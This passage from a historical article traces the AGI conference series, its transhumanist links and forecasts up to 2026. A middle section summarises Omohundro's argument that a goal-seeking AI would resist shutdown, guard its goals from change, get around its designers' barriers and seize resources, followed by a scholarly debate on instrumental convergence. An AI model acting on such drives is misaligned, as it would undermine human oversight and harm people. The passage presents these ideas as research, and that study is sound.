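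Klein's transhumanist background is easiest to see here. The proceedings' editors thanked Klein, D'Mello and McCauley for preparing the conference, and Klein and Natasha Vita-More for helping with the workshop. Vita-More was a prominent transhumanist. A biographical note in one of Terasem's journals credits her with founding both the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organisation, and the transhumanist movement itself, though the movement had several founders. It is not clear whether Klein brought her in.

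Vita-More also gave a paper, "The Law of Intended Consequences: Designing Possible Futures". The title turns the usual warning about unintended consequences into a task for designers. In her Terasem essay on the same theme, she recommended teaching people to cope with change through role-playing, scenario planning and systems thinking, and asked how much technology would be too much.

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin gave a paper called "Open Source AI". His related proposal, *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, begins with the assumptions that underlie human society, namely that people are roughly equal in intelligence, share some values by nature, and have limited lifespans of similar length. Hibbard expected technology to undo all of these. He therefore proposed that society should permit a mind smarter than people only if it cares how satisfied every intelligent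 being is with its life in the long run. Such a mind would give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and would keep relearning how to recognise people and their emotions. Hibbard included indefinite lifespan, which the Immortality Institute had campaigned for, among the changes that society would have to absorb.

### "The Basic AI Drives"

The workshop's best-known paper was by Omohundro, who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems. He had only ten minutes to present it. Arkin had joked at the end of his talk on military robots that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro referred to the joke and argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous unless its designers were very careful.

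The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The argument covers any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and however the system works inside. Omohundro developed the argument in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

1. A system that can improve its own software will want to, because a better algorithm helps it in everything it does afterwards. It will treat any barrier that its designers put in the way as one more problem to solve.

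2. A careless change could alter the system's goals as well as its abilities. Before changing anything, it will therefore want to understand itself and make its goals explicit.

3. It will try to make its preferences consistent. Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, spending money at every step and getting nowhere by its own standards. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids being exploited in this way only if it acts as though it maximises expected utility,

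$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

where *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s*, and *U*(*s*) is how much the agent values that outcome.

4. It will protect its utility function, *U*, from change. An agent that loves books has every reason to stop an arsonist from giving it the goal of burning them, because its future self would then work against what it wants now.

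5. It will also protect the way it measures success. If the robot's goal is to raise the number in its register of games won, it can simply change the number. If the goal is to win actual games, cheating of this kind achieves nothing.

6. It will resist being switched off, since a robot that is off wins no games.

7. It will try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these are useful for almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

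Omohundro allowed for exceptions to the fourth step, including one he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent might deliberately adopt a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and let its rivals know so that they would leave it alone. He thought such cases were odd but didn't affect the general rule. He also insisted that forbidding self-improvement wouldn't work. He said a system given a revulsion against changing its own code might build another agent to do the job.

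Omohundro's argument has lasted. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, found his reasoning "intuitively compelling" but mainly philosophical, and tried to put it in mathematical form. The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims is now usually called instrumental convergence.

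In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that this doesn't show an agent will seek it. Money would help with many of his own goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one would also have to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

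Alexander Turner had already answered part of this in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He pointed out that an AI may know what people want and still not do it, unless its objective matches human values. He also proved that, under fairly broad conditions, gaining power is the best way to achieve most possible objectives. Thorstad replies that the theorems still don't cover power-seeking on a catastrophic scale.

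Thorstad's objection seems to succeed against the seventh step as Omohundro stated it in the talk. The chess robot tramples on people because it has only one goal, and a system with other values might not. But Omohundro had also said that designers could counteract the drives, and he ended by urging them to build in human values. People still disagree about how reliably designers can do that, and a chatbot's polite refusal is weak evidence of how a system with real power would behave.

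### De Garis's question

At the main conference, Hugo de Garis, by then at Wuhan University, described a project to build an artificial brain for China out of evolved neural networks. At the workshop, he gave a paper on the "artilect war" he had predicted in his book. During the meeting, he also asked the audience how many of them would still go "full speed ahead" if AGI turned out to have a high likelihood of causing human extinction.

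Omohundro looked round, expecting to see no hands, and "was shocked that half of the audience raised their hands". He gave the only account of the vote, and he was estimating from his seat. Some people may have been showing off or enjoying a thought experiment. Still, optimism can't explain the result, because they were asked to assume that extinction was likely.

On 19 March he described the vote to a meeting of the World Transhumanist Association as an example of a dangerous trend "among some futurists", though by his own description the people at the vote were scientists. He told the transhumanists to start from humanitarianism and from what most people already find precious.

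## The conference series and its transhumanist connections after 2008

### Klein at AGI-09 and AGI-11

AGI-09 took place in Arlington, Virginia, from 6 to 9 March 2009. Goertzel chaired it. Its *Preliminary Call for Papers* (2008) lists Klein, still of Novamente, among the 11 members of the organising committee. The committee had grown from six members the year before and now included people from IBM and AT&T. As in Memphis, Klein was not on the programme committee and did not chair a session.

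Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009) report in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* that the conference received 67 submissions, substantially more than the year before. They accepted 33 as full papers and added 13 position papers. The organisers capped registration at 150. In *2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel apologised to a mailing list for logicians for forgetting to send it the call months earlier.

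Klein was not on the committees for the 2010 conference in Lugano, Switzerland, but he returned for AGI-11, which Google hosted at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), in the AGI-11 proceedings, list the local committee as Klein, the entrepreneur Rod Furlan, and Google's Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The *Contact* page on the AGI Conference website named Klein, "together with Ben Goertzel", as "one of the creators of the AGI Conference Series" and gave his email address for questions. This is the clearest credit Klein received for the series, but it comes from the organisers themselves and omits Franklin and Wang, who had chaired committees for the first conference.

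The August 2011 proceedings are the last in the series known to list Klein. He was not on the organising committees from 2012 to 2015, and no known statement explains why.

Klein was also connected to the 2011 meeting through ASIM, a group that wanted to move human minds onto other hardware. In *AGI-11 Conference Mountain View 3-7 August 2011*, ASIM called him and the neuroscientist Randal Koene members of its core group. ASIM argued that its project was a subset of AGI, one that starts from a copy of a particular person's mind instead of a newly designed one. The argument joins living on in a machine with building a machine that thinks, two interests that were separate in Klein's 2004 book. Klein himself may not have put it the same way.

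### The Singularity Summit and Singularity University

Between the first two conferences, Klein also publicised the Singularity Institute's annual public meeting. In *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, Klein (2008) told the SL4 mailing list on 29 August that registration was open for the event in San Jose on 25 October, which had room for 500 people. He wrote from his Novamente address and began "My fellow Singularitarians". This is one of the few surviving places where Klein describes his own allegiance, though he may only have been trying to be friendly to a list full of Singularitarians.

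The rest of the message is a press announcement, which names Tyler Emerson as the Summit's curator and gives Klein no role. Klein's company, Novamente, was one of the Summit's partners. The speakers included Yudkowsky and Goertzel, and the announcement described Goertzel as both chief executive of Novamente and research director of the Singularity Institute. Kurzweil and Minsky, who had both written for Klein's 2004 book, were also due to speak.

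Peter Diamandis, head of the X Prize Foundation, was another of the speakers. In 2009 he and Kurzweil opened Singularity University on a NASA site in California. Its first class of 40 students, from 13 countries, spent nine weeks on fast-moving technologies and a project meant to help a billion people within a decade. In HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis thanked the staff and teaching fellows and named four people, including Klein. He gave a title only for Salim Ismail, the executive director, so Klein's job there is unknown. Two years later, the AGI-11 proceedings still listed Singularity University as Klein's affiliation.

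### Goertzel, Yudkowsky, Vita-More and de Garis

Goertzel held the most formal posts on both sides. He became the Singularity Institute's research director in 2007, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and that year the institute added fostering a community of AGI researchers to its mission. In 2008 it gave a grant to found OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Novamente donated the software and designs it had produced since 2001. Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for 11 interns. The institute did help AGI research, but only briefly. Emerson left in early 2009, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

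Goertzel was also active in the transhumanist movement itself. A later biography from the Brain Preservation Foundation lists him as vice chairman of Humanity+ (formerly the World Transhumanist Association), an adviser to Singularity University, and general chair of the AGI conferences. Dambrot (2011) interviewed him after he spoke at the Transhumanism Meets Design conference.

Yudkowsky took part in the AGI meetings much less. He cofounded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and announced his early plans on transhumanist mailing lists. His next known contribution after the 2006 safety panel is a short paper, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", which the conference website lists among the posters at AGI-11. According to AGI Conference's *Schedule*, his colleagues Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman spoke at a workshop on ethics there, as did Omohundro. In the same session,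 Mark Waser presented what he called a "simpler, safer, and wiser" alternative to Friendly AI.

The Singularity Institute also had an earlier link to Klein through a presentation on AI and existential risk that it gave at the Immortality Institute's Life Extension Conference in 2005. Timelines lists the presentation but doesn't name the speaker. Klein's organisation therefore had AI on its programme before the 2006 workshop, though this isn't evidence of what he thought of it.

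Vita-More had helped to build the transhumanist movement, but AGI-08 is the only AGI conference where she is known to have presented. De Garis spoke in 2006 and 2008, chaired the session on artificial brains in 2009, and was on the programme committee in 2010, but no source found so far shows that he held a post in a transhumanist or Singularity organisation. He and Goertzel also both held positions at Xiamen University in China.

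### Links and overlaps

Appearing on the same list is weak evidence of a link between two people. Diamandis and Klein, for example, were both connected to the 2008 Summit, but nothing shows that they met through it. The evidence is stronger in a few other cases.

The 2012 conference, AGI-12, took place in Oxford. IIIM's *Call for Papers* (2012) lists a local committee that included Nick Bostrom, author of the transhumanist FAQ, and his colleagues Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord and Stuart Armstrong. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute helped organise a two-day conference on the risks of AGI, which the Oxford Martin School described as the second part of AGI-12. In *Volunteers for AGI12*, Sandberg (2012) asked members of an Oxford transhumanist mailing list to help at the conference and offered them free admission. Klein had done much the same for the earlier meetings.

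Koene met Suzanne Gildert at AGI-10 in Lugano, and they later founded Carboncopies, an organisation devoted to uploading minds. ASIM credits the conference with bringing them together.

Many of the academics had no evident tie to any of these groups. John Laird, of the Soar project, led a session in Arlington on evaluating AGI systems, and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute led one on logic. Pascal Hitzler of Karlsruhe and Włodzisław Duch of Nicolaus Copernicus University in Poland helped organise the meeting. AGI Conference's *Committees* lists some distinguished computer scientists on the 2010 programme committee, including Leslie Valiant of Harvard, Robert Schapire of Princeton and Richard Sutton of Alberta. Agreeing to review papers is a small commitment, but academics of this standing had been hard to interest in AGI a few years earlier.

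Some of them worked on questions that the futurists had raised. At AGI-11, Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech and Mark Ring of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own code, which was also the starting point of Omohundro's argument in Memphis. They built on AIXI, the ideal agent that Pankov had discussed there. Their agent gives each history *h* of actions and observations a value

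$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o \mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

where *u* is how much the agent likes that history, *w* discounts what lies further in the future, and ρ is the probability of observing *o* after taking action *a*. Changing *u* and *w* produces agents that seek rewards, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge.

Orseau and Ring then asked whether each agent would accept what they called the Simpleton Gambit. In it, a completely trusted scientist offers an operation that will make the recipient happy, all-knowing or immortal, immediately and forever, but as intelligent as a stone. Their formal model let them work out an answer for each kind of agent, although they presented their conclusions as informal arguments, not full proofs.

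### Goertzel's forecast and Shane Legg

In 2006 Goertzel correctly predicted a renaissance of AGI research within the AI community in 5 to 15 years, or between about 2011 and 2021. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015 with the same aim. By 2021 two of the best-funded laboratories in the world were working openly on AGI, which had received no attention at mainstream conferences when Goertzel started.

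Legg co-wrote the chapter on definitions of intelligence in the 2006 proceedings and joined the programme committee for AGI-10. He served on the committee again in 2011, this time with Hassabis. DeepMind already existed, but the proceedings still list both men under the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience centre in London. The Center for AI Safety now lists Legg as DeepMind's "Chief AGI Scientist".

The Singularity Summit helped DeepMind more directly than the AGI conferences did. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes how Hassabis and Legg used the 2010 Summit to approach Peter Thiel, who had cofounded the event and donated to the Singularity Institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. There is no comparable evidence that the AGI conferences brought DeepMind money or provided its research programme.

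Goertzel was less successful in predicting which methods would succeed. Most of the early conference papers he valued described architectures with many specialised parts. Deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, brought AGI into mainstream research. DeepMind combined it with reinforcement learning, and its 2015 paper in *Nature* described a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. From 2017, laboratories scaled up the transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models.

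Some work on these methods did appear at the AGI meetings. Schmidhuber, Alex Graves and three colleagues had a four-page paper at AGI-11 called "On Fast Deep Nets for AGI Vision". Graves later co-wrote the Atari paper, as did Hassabis, Legg and Joel Veness, who had led the 2010 work on approximating AIXI. Goertzel had also expected people to "jump all over" even a moderate breakthrough, and they did when someone else made one.

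Goertzel has not changed his mind about the design. His current system, Hyperon, still has the probabilistic logic, artificial economy of attention and evolutionary learning that Novamente had in 2006. In a 2026 post, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he accepts that transformers may be a key component of an AGI but says that they are "not even the main architecture". He argues that a tenfold increase in computing power now only about doubles performance on benchmarks, and that scaled-up language models still lack proper memory and the ability to inspect the steps of their own reasoning.

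A reader replied under the post that the coding agent Claude Code already does something like this. It writes its reasoning as a program, runs it, looks at the result and tries again. The reply is a good one because it suggests that a system can get much of what Goertzel wants by using outside tools. The pace of progress since then also makes it hard to believe that the mainstream approach has stalled, although today's agents rely on much more than bigger transformers.

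The two men's forecasts are now fairly close. Goertzel thinks human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months of his post, but says it could easily take 36 to 48. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally estimating it at 65%. By "Minimal AGI" he means, roughly, an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

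### The series in 2026

The AGI Society, a nonprofit that Goertzel chairs, now runs the conferences. Its brochure, *The 19th Annual World Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), dates the society's work to 2006, the year of the workshop, but counts the Memphis conference as the first in the series. The brochure's contact address belongs to SingularityNET, the decentralised AI organisation that Goertzel founded in 2017. The conferences have a wide range of speakers but are still closely tied to Goertzel.

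The society scheduled its latest conference, AGI-26, for 27 to 30 July 2026 at San Francisco State University and online. Catenaa's *AGI Conference to Convene Researchers in San Francisco* (2026) names Matt Iklé, who had written papers with Goertzel for AGI-11, as conference chair. Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) lists among the speakers the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the biologist Michael Levin, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of relying on language models alone. It also lists Neil Gershenfeld of MIT, who was on the speaker list Klein sent to SL4 in 2008.

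The society describes the series in its call for papers, *AGI-26*, as "the only major conference series devoted wholly and specifically" to creating general intelligence. The organisers used the same words for AGI-09. The description meant more then, when AGI researchers had few other places to go. The largest AI companies now pursue AGI, and a researcher who wants to work on it does not need a specialist conference.

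The AGI Society has begun to assess claims that AGI has been achieved. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to a set of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. But the society found no generally accepted test of AGI. Wang and Goertzel had faced a milder version of this problem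 in 2006, when no system was capable enough for the definition to matter much.

Vita-More has also returned to the subject with her Human+ AI Project, which brings together AI, longevity science, philosophy and the arts. She traces the project to an early design for human enhancement and to her AGI-08 paper. Its first event, which Kurzweil opened on 9 January 2026, dealt with Yudkowsky's view that advanced AI threatens human existence. The project's organisers argue that Yudkowsky's examples assume machines with rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. They announced a further discussion with Goertzel, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss and the transhumanist Max More on approaches such as having a machine learn people's goals by cooperating with them.
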